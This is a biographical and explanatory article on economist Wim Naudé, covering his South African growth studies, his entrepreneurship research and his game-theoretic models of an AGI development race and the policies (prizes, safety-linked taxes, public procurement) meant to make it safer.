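# Wim Naudé: a development economist's path to artificial intelligence

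## Training and early work in South Africa and Oxford, to 2006

Wim Naudé, born in 1968, is a South African economist who became known for studying entrepreneurship and economic growth in poor countries. Since 2018 he has also written about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people, beginning with a paper with Nicola Dimitri on the race to build one. He treats AGI much as an economist would treat any other technology, as something that firms compete for, that governments can tax or buy, and that affects growth depending partly on whether people have the income to buy what it produces.

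His home field is development economics, the study of why some countries are poor and how their incomes and living conditions rise. Much of it concerns structural transformation, the shift of workers and output from farming to manufacturing and services. Naudé specialises in entrepreneurship, meaning starting and running a business. He treats it as a choice of occupation, in which a person compares what a business might earn with what a job would pay. Where there are no jobs, a person may open a stall because there is no better option. Much of his work, on both Africa and AI, came out as discussion papers, which research institutes circulate before, or instead of, journal publication.

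### Degrees and posts

Naudé studied at Potchefstroom University for Christian Higher Education, now part of North-West University, and at the University of Warwick in England. He took an MSc at Warwick in 1991 and, according to the African Studies Centre Leiden's profile *Wim Naudé*, won its Shiv Nath Prize in development economics.

Naudé took his doctorate at Potchefstroom, where he submitted his thesis, Naude (1993), *Social Accounting Matrices and Computable General Equilibrium Modelling in South Africa*, in May 1993 under J.H.P. van Heerden. Some sources date the degree to 1994, which may be the year the university conferred it. RePEc, an online index of economics research, lists Warwick for his "terminal degree", most likely through confusion with his master's. The entry gives no year or adviser, and the page invites readers to amend it.

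The thesis belongs to a technical branch of economics that uses social accounting matrices and computable general equilibrium models. A social accounting matrix is a square table of all the payments in an economy in a given year. Each sector, household group and government body has a row for what it receives and a column for what it spends, and the two must add up to the same total. A computable general equilibrium model adds equations for how buyers and sellers respond to prices, and a computer then searches for the prices at which every market balances. An economist can use such a model to trace the effects of a lower gold price, for example, on mining wages, household spending and tax revenue. In the same year as the thesis, Naude and Brixen (1993) published a journal article on a model of this kind for the whole country, *On a provisional computable general equilibrium model for South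 Africa*, which the library catalogue files under mining and gold.

Naudé was already uneasy about what such models can prove when he submitted a thesis full of them in 1993. *Enkele prinsipiële fasette* (Naudé, 1993), an Afrikaans essay published that year in the journal *Koers*, argued that economists had taken up mathematics in imitation of the natural sciences, hoping to find laws free of value judgements, and that chaos theory and quantum physics had since undermined that hope. He welcomed the change, as a Christian economist writing for a Christian readership. He also set out the economist Adolph Lowe's view that general equilibrium models are planning aids whose results express the modeller's own opinions in numbers.

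In 1994 he went to the Centre for the Study of African Economies at the University of Oxford. The African Studies Centre Leiden lists him there as "Research Fellow and Lecturer", while the World Bank's author page, *Wim Naudé*, lists him as "Lecturer and Research Officer". Neither gives an end date.

Naudé's publications are a better guide to his South African career than his profiles. In the 1993 *Koers* essay, he gave his affiliation as Potchefstroom's economics department. By January 2004 he was on the same campus, in the Research Unit of North-West University's Faculty of Economic and Management Sciences. *Regional applied general equilibrium modelling* (Rossouw, 2007), a doctoral thesis from that campus, names "Prof. W.A. Naude" as supervisor. It is unclear when he became a professor or exactly when he returned from Oxford.

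According to the Leiden profile and the Economic Research Forum's *Wim Naudé*, he also served for five years, dated 2000–2006, as an elected local councillor for the African National Congress (ANC), the country's governing party since 1994. The wording is nearly identical, so the two profiles probably draw on one text that he supplied, and they count as a single source. The dates fit one full council term, which ran from the December 2000 municipal elections to those of March 2006, a little over five years. Both profiles call this the country's first democratic local government, which is true of the permanent municipalities, though voters had chosen transitional councils in the mid-1990s. Neither names his municipality. Both also state that the finance minister appointed him in 2005 to the council of Statistics South Africa, the national statistics agency. INCLUDE's *Wim Naudé*, a shorter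 profile from a development research platform, mentions both roles without dates.

### Cities, harbours and local growth

Naudé's council seat and his research both concerned local economic development. The constitution made the new municipalities responsible for it, and Naudé wanted to know whether they could influence it. His main attempt at an answer was *An Inquiry into Cities and their Role in Subnational Economic Growth* (Naudé and Krugell, 2003), an article in the *Journal of African Economies* written with his Potchefstroom colleague Waldo Krugell. UNU-WIDER, the United Nations research institute in Helsinki that Naudé later joined, issued the study in its own series a month later (Naudé and Krugell, 2004).

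They began with South Africa's uneven economic geography. A fifth of the country's towns and cities produced 82 per cent of its output in 2000. Average income in the richest fifth of places was 25,277 rand a head, against 5,452 rand in the poorest fifth. Six metropolitan areas, with 31 per cent of the people, accounted for about 55 per cent of output. Apartheid had caused some of this unevenness by confining much of the Black population to rural "homelands" and dividing the cities by race, which held back the normal growth of towns.

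The study has evidence that the big cities were too big, and also that they were too small. One test measures the largest city's share of the combined size of the five largest. If Johannesburg and the adjoining East Rand count as one city, that share is 38 per cent, well above the 25 per cent that earlier research had suggested was best for growth in a middle-income country. The other test measures how quickly city size falls with rank. In many countries the second city is about half the size of the first and the third about a third, a regularity known as Zipf's law. For the 123 largest South African places, size fell with rank to the power 0.75 instead of 1, which would make the second city about 60 per cent of the size of the first. By this measure the cities were unusually even in size, which Naudé and Krugell took as a sign that they were too small to give firms the full benefit of clustering.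 The two results may be compatible, since the first concerns only the largest city and the second the whole ranking, but together they don't give planners clear advice.

The core of the study is a regression, a statistical estimate of how several factors at once go together with an outcome. The outcome was the growth of income per head between 1990 and 2000 in the country's magisterial districts, of which there were 353. The underlying equation is the standard one for testing whether poor places catch up:

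ln y(2000) − ln y(1990) = −(1 − e^(−10β)) ln y(1990) + γX + ε

Here y is a district's income per head, β is the yearly rate at which that income closes the gap to its own long-run level, X is the other factors, and ε is the part the equation leaves unexplained. The other factors included the share of residents with higher education, unemployment in 1990, population density, the share of manufacturing in output, and distance from the main markets and harbours. Naudé and Krugell measured distance as each place's average distance from Johannesburg, Durban, Cape Town, Pretoria and Port Elizabeth, giving more weight to the cities with more output.

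Four factors were statistically significant. Districts with higher incomes in 1990 grew more slowly (coefficient −1.206), as did those with more unemployment (−0.397) and those farther from the markets and ports (−1.046). Districts with more graduates grew faster (0.4). Density, manufacturing and big-city status had no clear effect of their own. All the factors together accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in growth.

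From the first coefficient, Naudé and Krugell derived a catch-up rate of 1.2 per cent a year, at which half of any gap would remain after about 58 years. Their derivation is hard to follow. In their equation, the coefficient on 1990 income cannot fall below −1 however fast poor places catch up, and a rate of 1.2 per cent requires a coefficient near −0.11. There must be some rescaling between the reported coefficient and the rate, so the signs of the estimates are safer to rely on than their sizes.

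The evidence on firms comes mostly from the distance result and the checks on it. South Africa has no navigable rivers, its industrial heartland lies far inland, and about 98 per cent of its exports leave by sea. A manufacturer in a remote town pays to transport both materials and finished goods, so the same machines and workers generate less income there than near a port. When Naudé and Krugell split the distance measure in two, they found that distance to Durban, the harbour, mattered much more than distance to Johannesburg, the largest home market. They inferred that access to foreign customers might matter more than access to domestic ones. Durban was also the only big city whose growth was associated with growth in the rest of the country.

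The effect of education, by contrast, was no longer significant once they removed the six large cities from the sample. Their explanation is that skills are most useful where skilled people are close together, because workers learn from one another, firms copy their neighbours, and a firm that needs a specialist supplier can find one. Firms therefore go where other firms already are, which enlarges the market and draws in more firms. Economists call this cumulative causation. It is discouraging for a small-town council, which can fix a road or court an investor but can't change the town's distance from Durban or bring in a few hundred firms at once.

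But many small places grew quickly. The twenty fastest averaged 14.3 per cent a year, though they started from almost nothing and together produced less than 1 per cent of national output. Several were in the former Transkei, a homeland that South Africa reabsorbed in 1994, so new public spending or better record-keeping may explain part of the growth. The spread of incomes across all places narrowed by about 11 per cent over the decade, nearly all of it among the poorest fifth of places. After 1996, as the country opened to trade, the overall spread widened slightly again.

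Naudé and Krugell called their results fragile. They had chosen the factors partly by custom, had no measure of roads or other capital, and could not control for how efficient each place already was in 1990. The education figures date from 2000, the end of the period, so graduates may have moved to fast-growing cities as much as they caused the growth. Naudé and Krugell would have preferred to follow each place over many years, but their data covered too short a period.

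### Geography and institutions across Africa

Data on whole countries go back further than the district figures, so Naudé (2004), *The effects of policy, institutions and geography on economic growth in Africa*, could use the method that those figures had ruled out. The study covers African countries from 1970 to 1990 and takes most of its data from the Penn World Tables, a standard set of national accounts made comparable across countries.

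The question came from a dispute then at its height. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues had argued in 2001 that institutions, such as secure property rights and limits on rulers, explain why some former colonies are rich and others poor. As evidence they used the death rates of early European settlers. They argued that where many settlers died, colonial powers set up regimes to extract wealth instead of building institutions for people who meant to stay, and that these regimes outlived colonial rule. Their opponents argued that geography makes countries poor directly, through disease, poor soils and distance from the sea.

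Naudé analysed the data with five estimation methods, because results in this kind of work can depend on the method. The simplest compares countries with one another, and its estimate for a measured factor may include the effect of an unmeasured one. A fixed-effects estimate deals with that problem by removing every lasting difference between countries, but this also removes permanent geographic features, such as being landlocked. He judged a dynamic version of the generalised method of moments the best of the five. It allows for the influence of past growth on present growth, and it uses earlier values of a factor in place of current ones, which reduces the risk of mistaking a result of growth for its cause.

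Poorer African countries tended to catch up, other things being equal. Literacy, investment, foreign direct investment and the concentration of people in cities were associated with faster growth. Government spending, high settler mortality, malaria, a large land area and having no coast were associated with slower growth. The effect of malaria was particularly large and held up across methods. Naudé concluded that it makes little sense to treat institutions and geography as competing explanations, because geography may have shaped the institutions.

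That reading is reasonable, but the evidence for it is less independent than it looks. Malaria was one of the main causes of settler deaths, so settler mortality and present-day malaria partly measure the same disease environment. No estimator can fully separate the lasting effects of bad institutions from the continuing effects of illness. The results on coasts and cities don't share this weakness, and they agree with the South African study that a firm far from the sea and from other firms is at a disadvantage its owner can do little about. In both studies, location explains much of what a business-school account might credit to the founder.

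Naudé was meanwhile studying individual exporters. The RePEc author page *Wim Naudé* lists a 2002 comparison of manufacturing in South Africa and the rest of Africa, a 2003 study of competitiveness across regions, and a 2005 study that used a survey of firms to find out what makes a manufacturer export.

His longest partnership, with the German economist Thomas Gries, also began in these years, with work on foreign investors. In 2001 the two and three co-authors produced a study of German firms in South Africa, and in 2005 they edited a book on multinationals and growth in Africa with Bernard Michael Gilroy. Gries later co-wrote many of Naudé's theoretical papers, including several on AI. In one of the earlier ones, from 2008, Naudé returned to the harbour question with Gries and Marianne Matthee, this time examining how far from a port an exporting firm should set up.

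## Entrepreneurship and development in Helsinki and Maastricht, 2007 to 2017

In 2007 Naudé became a Senior Research Fellow at UNU-WIDER in Helsinki, which does applied research on how developing economies change. He directed its two-year project "Promoting Entrepreneurial Capacity" and wrote the project's policy brief, *Promoting Entrepreneurship in Developing Countries* (2010). The project studied whether and how entrepreneurs help a country develop, how they might derail its development, and how they cope with war. Case studies from Afghanistan, Burundi, Iraq and elsewhere described firms that survived fighting by moving production, using simpler technology or putting off long-term investment.

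In 2011 he moved to the Maastricht School of Management in the Netherlands, which taught many students and managers from developing countries. He was its dean from 2012 to 2018, according to a profile credited to RWTH Aachen University. He was also a professorial fellow at UNU-MERIT, the United Nations University's institute for innovation and technology in Maastricht. In January 2013 he became a research fellow of IZA, a labour economics institute in Bonn that later published much of his writing on AI in its discussion paper series. From 2014 he held a chair at Maastricht University, listed on the World Bank's author page as "Business and Entrepreneurship in Emerging Markets".

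### Whether poor countries lack entrepreneurs

In the 2000s, donors and governments were paying to promote entrepreneurship in countries where a large share of the population was already self-employed. Naudé found this perplexing and set out his objection in *Entrepreneurship is not a Binding Constraint on Growth and Development* (Naudé, 2009), a UNU-WIDER research paper about the poorest countries. *World Development* published a later version in 2011.

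A constraint on growth is binding if loosening it would make the economy grow faster with everything else unchanged. A town with thirty would-be millers and no electricity gains nothing from another miller. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) had made the idea fashionable. It arranged the possible constraints in a decision tree and discussed the evidence an economist would need at each branch. So Naudé could grant that entrepreneurs are useful, even indispensable, and still deny that a shortage of them keeps the poorest countries poor.

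His first piece of evidence is that poor countries seem to have no shortage of entrepreneurs. In the introduction to a journal issue he edited from the project, *Entrepreneurship, developing countries, and development economics* (Naudé, 2009), he noted that start-up rates and self-employment are much higher in India than in the Netherlands or Finland. So is "opportunity" entrepreneurship, where people choose to start a business to exploit an opening they have seen. He took this to mean that poor countries offer many openings and that people are taking them. The economist Nathaniel Leff had reached a similar view in 1979. He thought entrepreneurs in developing countries had done so well that their success was now causing problems, with a few large firms running industries and gaps in wealth widening.

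Many scholars of business disagreed. Naudé quoted one who wrote that the more entrepreneurs an economy has, the faster it will grow, and another who called the entrepreneur the engine of growth. Christopher Boudreaux noted in a 2026 review that such claims persist. They have a serious theory behind them. Universities and large companies produce more knowledge than they use, and a new firm can sell an idea that would otherwise have gone unused. The new firm also threatens older ones, which must improve or close. If growth comes from knowledge, and new firms put more of it to use, more new firms should mean more growth.

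In the 2011 article, Naudé based part of his answer on his opponents' own writings. Most of them credit growth to the innovative entrepreneur, who brings a new product or process to market, while the "replicative" entrepreneur, who opens another shop like the others, merely earns a living. They also expect innovators to matter most in rich countries, which already use the best available technology and can only grow by improving on it. A poor country can grow for decades by adopting what exists elsewhere. On this reading, the scholars who praised entrepreneurs most highly had implicitly agreed with him about the poorest countries. He also cited research on entrepreneurial regions across the world, which found that governments played a large part in starting their growth and a smaller part later.

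The statistics were weak evidence for either Naudé or his opponents. *Entrepreneurship and economic development*, Naudé's (2012) survey of the field, reported that cross-country studies disagree on whether entrepreneurship raises growth, productivity or employment. They do tend to find a U-shaped relation with income, in which business activity is high in poor countries, lower in middle-income ones and higher again in rich ones. Development may therefore cause entrepreneurship as much as the reverse. The data covered short periods and were hard to compare across countries, and Naudé warned in the policy brief that "the absence of evidence should not be taken as evidence of absence".

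A more serious problem is that start-up rates count a street trader and the founder of a factory as one entrepreneur each. If people who can run a productive firm are scarce, India's high rate could hide the scarcity completely. In a passage quoted by the economist Arnold Kling in *Entrepreneurs and Development*, Rafael La Porta and Andrei Shleifer later argued that development is limited by the supply of educated entrepreneurs, who build modern firms that gradually displace informal ones. Kling doubted the causal claim, since educated entrepreneurs might appear because a country is developing. If a poor region gained a number of capable founders while its laws and infrastructure stayed the same, and then grew much faster, that would be strong evidence against Naudé.

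If a country repaired its institutions and productive firms still failed to appear, that would also count against the usual alternative view, that bad institutions are the binding constraint. *Out with the sleaze, in with the ease* (Naudé, 2009), his study of 60 countries from 2003 to 2007, offers some evidence of this. He concluded that better governance and cheaper start-up procedures may not be enough to encourage the kind of entrepreneurship that matters for growth.

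Naudé left room for this. He ended the discussion in the 2011 article by allowing that institutions and entrepreneurship together may hold some countries back, and in the 2012 survey he wanted policy to focus on the quality of entrepreneurs and on what they use their talents for. That brings him fairly close to La Porta and Shleifer. There is still little reason to think that a very poor country will grow faster just because more of its people open businesses. This claim is narrower than the 2011 article's title, but it is useful to a donor.

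### Start-ups and the move out of farming

At about the same time, Naudé and Thomas Gries published a model in which entrepreneurs drive development, *Entrepreneurship and Structural Economic Transformation* (Gries and Naudé, 2010). Entrepreneurs can change an economy even when it has no shortage of them, so this is less of a contradiction than it sounds.

The starting point is W. Arthur Lewis's 1954 model, which divides a poor economy into a traditional sector, mostly farming, and a modern one. Farms have more workers than they need, so a worker can leave without reducing the harvest and add to output in the modern sector. A "capitalist" saves and invests the profits, which creates more modern jobs and draws in more workers. The model explains little about where the new firms that provide these jobs come from.

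Gries and Naudé put people with choices in the capitalist's place. Their traditional sector contains the self-employed who trade or make things to survive. Their modern sector has established firms and start-ups, and the founders of the start-ups have seen an opportunity. The transformation then proceeds roughly as follows:

1. A person with some ability for business finds a suitable opportunity and starts a firm outside the household. Gries and Naudé borrowed the mathematics for this from labour economics, where models of "matching" describe how jobseekers and vacancies find each other.
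2. The new firm hires workers whom the traditional sector can spare.
3. It sells parts or services to the larger firms that make finished goods, and some of these are new.
4. With more suppliers to choose from, the larger firms can specialise, which raises their productivity and lets them employ more people.

The benefits also reach the traditional sector, where productivity and employment rise too.

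The third step could go wrong. In his 2012 survey, Naudé compared the model with an earlier one by Antonio Ciccone and Kiminori Matsuyama, in which an economy with few specialised inputs uses primitive production methods. Its firms have little demand for new inputs, so nobody has much reason to start a company that makes them, and the economy keeps using primitive methods. A start-up that breaks this pattern benefits many other firms but collects only part of the gain. Its founder will therefore invest less than would be best for society, which is the usual economic case for a subsidy.

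In response to the financial crisis of 2008, they added a shock to finance and a shock to trade to the model in *Entrepreneurship, Structural Change and a Global Economic Crisis* (Gries and Naude, 2010). In the extended model, banks become fewer, spend more on monitoring borrowers and ask for more collateral, while international investors move their money to safer countries. This harms poor economies because fewer people start firms and fewer innovations are financed, which could slow the move out of farming even after trade recovers.

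These theoretical models show how start-ups could transform an economy if the assumptions hold, but they don't measure how much of any country's growth came from start-ups. Naudé's sharper claim about binding constraints needed that kind of measurement, and his own survey showed that the evidence was poor.

### When starting a firm is a real choice

Most of this debate treated entrepreneurship as a means to growth. In *Entrepreneurship and Human Development* (2010), Gries and Naudé asked when entrepreneurship is good for the entrepreneur. The *Journal of Public Economics* published the paper in 2011 in an issue honouring Amartya Sen.

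They used Sen's capability approach, which judges development by what people are able to do and be, with income as only one part. A "functioning" is an activity or state that a person values, such as being healthy, working or being respected. A "capability" is the real freedom to achieve a functioning. "Agency" is the ability to pursue one's own goals, which people lack when others coerce or oppress them. If two people eat nothing for a day, one because she is fasting and the other because she has no food, they have achieved the same thing but have very different capabilities.

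Gries and Naudé applied this reasoning to business. Many people value running a firm for its independence, sense of identity or way of life, and some give up a lot of income for it. They cited a study by Barton Hamilton in which the median entrepreneur, after ten years in business, could have earned 35 per cent more as an employee. But the value of being an entrepreneur depends on being free to do something else. For a woman who sells fruit by the road because nobody will hire her, entrepreneurship is no longer a valued functioning, even if the official figures count her as an entrepreneur.

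The formal model divides a fixed number of potential entrepreneurs, E, into those who run a firm, n, and "latent" entrepreneurs who would like to, u. It also divides business opportunities, Ω, into those already taken, n, those still open, ω, and those not worth taking, δ. Someone who takes one of the last kind is self-employed out of necessity, and the model counts that person among the non-entrepreneurs. The number of new firms in each period is

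new firms = μ ω^β (νu)^(1−β)

Here μ measures how well the economy brings people and opportunities together, ν measures how effectively each person searches, and β, between 0 and 1, is the weight of opportunities relative to searching. If β is one half, doubling both the open opportunities and the total search effort doubles the number of new firms, but doubling only one raises the number by about 41 per cent.

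People decide how hard to search by comparing two lives. Let v be what a person gets in each period from running a firm, w what the same person gets from the alternatives, and c the cost of searching. The lifetime gain from becoming an entrepreneur is then

V − W = (v − w + c) / (ρ + φ + m)

where ρ is how heavily people discount the future, φ is the chance that a firm fails, and m is the chance that a searcher finds a match. The cost c raises the gain because somebody who already has a firm can stop paying it. A larger gain makes people search harder, and they also search harder when there are more openings or fewer rivals. A higher cost per unit of search discourages them.

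Over time the economy settles at a point where new firms replace failing ones. Even then, some opportunities remain open while some would-be entrepreneurs can't start firms, just as vacancies and unemployment coexist in a labour market. Economists plot vacancies against unemployment on a "Beveridge curve", and Gries and Naudé drew a similar curve for start-ups. Cheaper information or simpler rules shift this curve inwards, so fewer people who want to start a firm are unable to. The two later developed the idea with Stefan Jungblut in *The entrepreneurship Beveridge curve* (2016), which treats scarce credit and stifling regulation as obstacles to matching entrepreneurs with opportunities.

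In their policy advice, Gries and Naudé called job creation and social security "pro-entrepreneurship", because people with a wage or a pension to fall back on start firms only if they want to. As an example, they noted that 5.2 per cent of people aged 50 to 80 were self-employed in France, which has good pensions, compared with 11.7 per cent in Italy, where pensions are less generous. The two countries differ in many other ways, so pensions may explain only part of the gap. Gries and Naudé also thought it a mistake to judge a support programme mainly by whether its firms grow or make profits, and warned that a policy that merely raises the number of start-ups could leave people worse off.

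The mathematics supports this advice less well than the verbal argument does. Gries and Naudé measured the benefit from entrepreneurship by n/E, the share of potential entrepreneurs who run a firm. In their model, a rise in w lowers that share because people with good jobs search less. Better jobs and pensions therefore look like a loss by this measure, although Sen's approach would count them as a gain because they give people more lives to choose from. The measure misses this gain because it records only what people end up doing.

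The very poor present a similar difficulty. Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo were puzzled that poor people seemed reluctant to commit to making more money. In the model, a low w should, other things being equal, make people search harder for something better. Gries and Naudé had to explain the reluctance by the low rewards of the available businesses and the high cost of searching. A person living at subsistence level who spends a week looking into a new trade gives up a week's food, and may lose everything if the venture fails. This is plausible, but it means the effect of poverty on search depends on magnitudes that the model does not specify.

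Naudé, José Ernesto Amorós and Oscar Cristi compared national happiness with rates of opportunity entrepreneurship. In the 2012 survey, Naudé reported that happiness rises with such entrepreneurship up to a point and then falls. He took this as provisional support for the view that not everybody should become an entrepreneur. This is an odd test of the capability approach, though, since Sen developed that approach partly because he doubted that reported happiness adequately measures how well people live.

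### Industry, innovation and automation

If the number of entrepreneurs was rarely the problem, governments needed another way to change what their economies produced. Naudé turned to manufacturing and industrial policy, meaning deliberate state support for particular kinds of production. RePEc lists two papers of his on industrial policy from 2010, a 2012 paper with Adam Szirmai on the importance of manufacturing, and later comparisons of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa.

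Naudé had already outlined in the policy brief his view that the right policy depends on a country's stage of development. In the poorest countries, the first task is to build a state that can keep order and enforce contracts. At the middle stage, a government may push firms into industries where the country does not yet have a natural advantage. Singapore and South Korea judged their local entrepreneurs too few or too weak in the 1950s and 1960s, so they brought in foreign ones and used public money to help firms take risks with foreign technology. Taiwan and Japan had stronger local firms and at first placed more limits on foreigners. Once a country's growth depends on invention, the state should interfere less.

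By 2012 he thought that aid programmes for business had neglected innovation. The usual advice was to increase competition, but Naudé warned that too much of it could prevent innovation in countries with weak banks. Firms there can often finance new products only from their own profits, and competition could eliminate those profits by pushing prices down. He was also wary of indiscriminate support. Banks that can't tell good founders from bad charge them all the same interest rate, so a rush of weak entrants raises the rate for strong ones. As evidence that innovation can increase employment, he cited a study of Brazilian manufacturers between 1996 and 2002, in which jobs grew 10.8 to 12.5 per cent more in firms that innovated than in similar firms that did not.

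He then studied the subject in a rich country, Germany, with Paula Nagler, who had worked with him on small household businesses in rural Africa. Their series of papers began with *Technological Innovation and Inclusive Growth in Germany* in 2017. A sequel covered German innovation, entrepreneurship and productivity from 1871 to 2015, and by 2021 they had written *The Rise and Fall of German Innovation*. Germany had the institutions and educated workforce that his African cases lacked, so its decline in innovation needed a different explanation. The search for one led to his later idea of the "ossified economy".

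Also in 2017, Naudé published *Entrepreneurship, Education and the Fourth Industrial Revolution in Africa* as an IZA discussion paper. The "fourth industrial revolution" refers to the spread of robots, AI and networked machines through industry. His earlier models suggest why this mattered for African jobs. In the 2010 model, a modern sector helps a poor country largely by hiring the workers that farming can spare, and a start-up that buys machines to do the work will hire fewer of them. The capability paper's reasoning implies that people left without wage work may be forced to open a stall. Yet the same technologies can make it easier to find customers, suppliers and information, which in the matching model produces more firms. Naudé took the more hopeful view. In 2018 he published *Brilliant Technologies and Brave Entrepreneurs*, which offered "a new narrative for African manufacturing",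 and in another paper that year he wrote of manufacturing's revival on the continent.

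## First papers on artificial intelligence and the AGI race, 2018 to 2021

Naudé's first paper on AGI came out in August 2018, a year after his discussion paper on the fourth industrial revolution in Africa. The main evidence for why he took up the subject is the order of his publications. RePEc lists a 2016 paper on whether European entrepreneurship was in crisis, then the studies of German innovation, then the first AI papers. This suggests that he came to AI while looking for what might end a slowdown in innovation. That fits his profile at the Global Labor Organization, a network of labour economists, which describes his subject as stagnation, "the great meta-problem of the 21st century", and AI as a particular interest within it.

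He came closest to an explanation in *'Artificial general intelligence', economic development and public policy*, an undated column with Nicola Dimitri, an economist at the University of Siena. They began with technology's role in making countries rich, citing research by Diego Comin and co-authors, who found that differences in technology already present in 1500 could explain 78 per cent of today's income gap between Africa and Western Europe. If technology matters that much, a machine that could invent things might raise incomes enormously. It might also destroy humanity, or serve only an elite, and so undo the progress that earlier inventions brought. In *An Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Gries, Naudé and Dimitri (2024) later added a professional motive: economists had said little about AGI and had left the debate to philosophers and computer scientists.

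The title page of Naudé's August 2018 paper lists RWTH Aachen University among his affiliations, and by April 2019 he was a visiting professor there while still at Maastricht. By January 2021, when the OECD's AI Policy Observatory interviewed him, he had moved to University College Cork in Ireland, where he held the chair in economics, according to KPSRL, a Dutch research platform. He kept the visiting post in Aachen and was also one of the Observatory's AI experts.

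### Who enters the race

In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2018) started from the worry that competition to build an AGI could make it unsafe. The first company or government to build one might gain an advantage that nobody could overcome. Teams competing for that advantage may cut corners, and the winner may then own an "unfriendly" AGI, one that harms humanity. The journal *AI & Society* published the paper in 2020.

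Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had modelled this danger in 2016. In their model, each team's score is its ability minus its level of safety precautions, and the highest score wins. Too many teams can set off a race to the bottom on safety. The outcome is safer when ability matters more, because teams then gain less by skimping on precautions. Naudé and Dimitri wanted to know how a government could influence the number of teams, which the earlier model took as given.

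They treated the race as an all-pay contest, in which every entrant bears the cost of its effort but only the winner takes the prize. There are two teams, and the prize is worth 1. If team i invests x<sub>i</sub> and its rival invests x<sub>j</sub>, team i's chance of building the AGI is

p<sub>i</sub> = a<sub>i</sub> x<sub>i</sub> / (b<sub>i</sub> + x<sub>i</sub> + x<sub>j</sub>)

Here a<sub>i</sub> is the best chance the team could have with its knowledge and technology, and b<sub>i</sub> measures how hard the research is. If b<sub>i</sub> is above zero, a team can fail even without a rival. Each unit of investment costs c<sub>i</sub>, so the team's expected profit is p<sub>i</sub> − c<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>. Naudé and Dimitri assumed that a team tries to maximize its chance of winning, as long as it does not expect to lose money.

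A little algebra then gives each team a "competition coefficient":

ρ<sub>i</sub> = a<sub>i</sub>/c<sub>i</sub> − b<sub>i</sub>

This is the largest combined investment by both teams at which team i still breaks even. The team with the higher coefficient can keep investing past the point where its rival would start to lose money, so the rival stays out.

Suppose that team 1 has a<sub>1</sub> = 0.4 and team 2 has a<sub>2</sub> = 0.3, and that b = 1 and c = 0.1 for both teams. Then ρ<sub>1</sub> = 0.4/0.1 − 1 = 3, and ρ<sub>2</sub> = 0.3/0.1 − 1 = 2. Team 1 invests 3, and its chance of winning is 0.4 × 3/4, or 30 per cent. If team 2 joined in, each unit it invested would cost 0.1 and add less than 0.075 to its expected winnings, so it invests nothing. Team 1 spends 0.3 for a 30 per cent chance at a prize worth 1, so its expected profit is zero.

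It is strange for a company to accept this, and the result depends heavily on whether it would. Naudé and Dimitri also worked out the case where the stronger team wants profit instead. In the example, team 1 would then invest only 0.75, team 2 would enter with 1.25, and the chance that either of them builds an AGI would fall to 22.5 per cent. The weaker team would be slightly more likely to win. Both teams also enter if both seek profit. The paper's introduction to the model mistakenly states the opposite, that there will be more competitors when the strongest firm cares about winning and not about profit.

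Naudé and Dimitri took the main result as good news because, if only the most competitive teams take part, the race will never be very crowded, and controlling AGI may be easier than Armstrong and his colleagues feared. They thought that about half a dozen teams could seriously compete. They based this number on American patent applications in machine learning, which Amazon, IBM and Google dominated, and made some allowance for Chinese firms such as Tencent and Alibaba. In the model itself, only one team enters unless the leading teams have exactly equal coefficients.

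The patent-based estimate has proved fairly accurate. A small group of companies still leads the field in 2026, although two of the leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, do not appear in the paper. The model's prediction has done worse, since several companies are spending heavily and none has deterred the others. One likely reason is that the model assumes every team accurately knows its own chances and everyone else's, whereas a company that overrates its technology will enter a race it ought to avoid. Another likely reason is that companies can sell what they build along the way.

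### Prizes, taxes and public contracts

Naudé and Dimitri allowed for such sales by adding an intermediate prize, α, for an AI that is advanced but not dominant. A team's best possible chance of ending up with only this lesser prize is d<sub>i</sub>. The team then behaves as if a<sub>i</sub> had risen to a<sub>i</sub> + αd<sub>i</sub>. If α is 0.4 and d is 0.5 for both teams in the example, team 1's coefficient rises from 3 to 5, and so does its investment. Its chance of building an AGI goes up from 30 to about 33 per cent, and it has a further chance of about 42 per cent of getting the lesser prize alone. (The formula printed in the paper would put the chance of AGI at 50 per cent, but that figure is the expected value of the two prizes together.)

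Naudé and Dimitri recommended that governments offer prizes of this kind. They argued that larger investments would improve the quality of research and might price out some of the teams. Neither benefit follows from their model, because Team 1 is still the only entrant and the model contains no measure of quality or safety. It shows only that a second prize makes AGI more likely. Naudé and Dimitri recognized this and concluded that public control would become more urgent, so a policy meant to improve safety would increase the need for further safeguards. If companies can already earn a lot by selling advanced AI, a public prize would also add to their existing incentive to develop it.

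Their tax has a clearer effect. The government would give the winning AGI a friendliness score f between 0 and 1 and tax the winning team's prize at the rate t = 1 − f, which ranges from nothing for a perfectly friendly AGI to the whole prize for the least friendly. The competition coefficient becomes (1 − t)a<sub>i</sub>/c<sub>i</sub> − b<sub>i</sub>. In the example without a second prize, a 50 per cent tax on both teams cuts team 1's investment from 3 to 1 and the chance of AGI from 30 to 20 per cent. At 75 per cent, team 1 also drops out, leaving no one in the race.

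Under Naudé and Dimitri's equations, a tax that depends on safety could also leave the race to a more careful team, even if that team is less able, though they did not work this out. Suppose that team 1's design would score 0.5 and team 2's would score 1. Team 1 then expects a tax of 50 per cent, which lowers its coefficient to 1, and it now stays out. Team 2 pays no tax, keeps its coefficient of 2 and enters. This possibility is a stronger argument for the tax than a general slowdown.

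All of this requires the government to measure friendliness, and the teams to know in advance what score they will get. Finding out whether an AGI will act in people's interests is a large part of what researchers call the control or alignment problem. A government with a reliable test could forbid the release of any system that failed it. Without one, the tax would fall on whatever officials could observe. The tax is also due only after somebody has built the AGI, and the owner of a system that can dominate the world may not pay it. A company might also move to a country with a lower rate.

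Public procurement, or purchasing by the state, avoids part of this difficulty because the buyer can set conditions before the work begins. Naudé and Dimitri suggested contracts that require developers to limit an AGI's autonomy or goals, or to test it first in a virtual world. They borrowed these ideas from the philosopher David Chalmers, who doubted that a virtual world could contain an AGI. They also pointed to the European Union's "innovation partnerships", in which public bodies and selected firms develop something together. In the column, they added that public money could help pay the high initial costs of research on friendly AGI.

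Their economic case for this is that a friendly AGI might be a "single best effort" public good, which one country or coalition can supply by its own effort and which then benefits everyone. They therefore wanted a coalition of governments such as the EU to lead the work, and accepted that this would amount to nationalising AGI. But in their own account of the race, the AGI's benefits depend on who owns it, and a coalition of governments would also be an owner with interests. The proposal replaces a private monopoly with a public one, which may be safer if voters and courts can restrain it.

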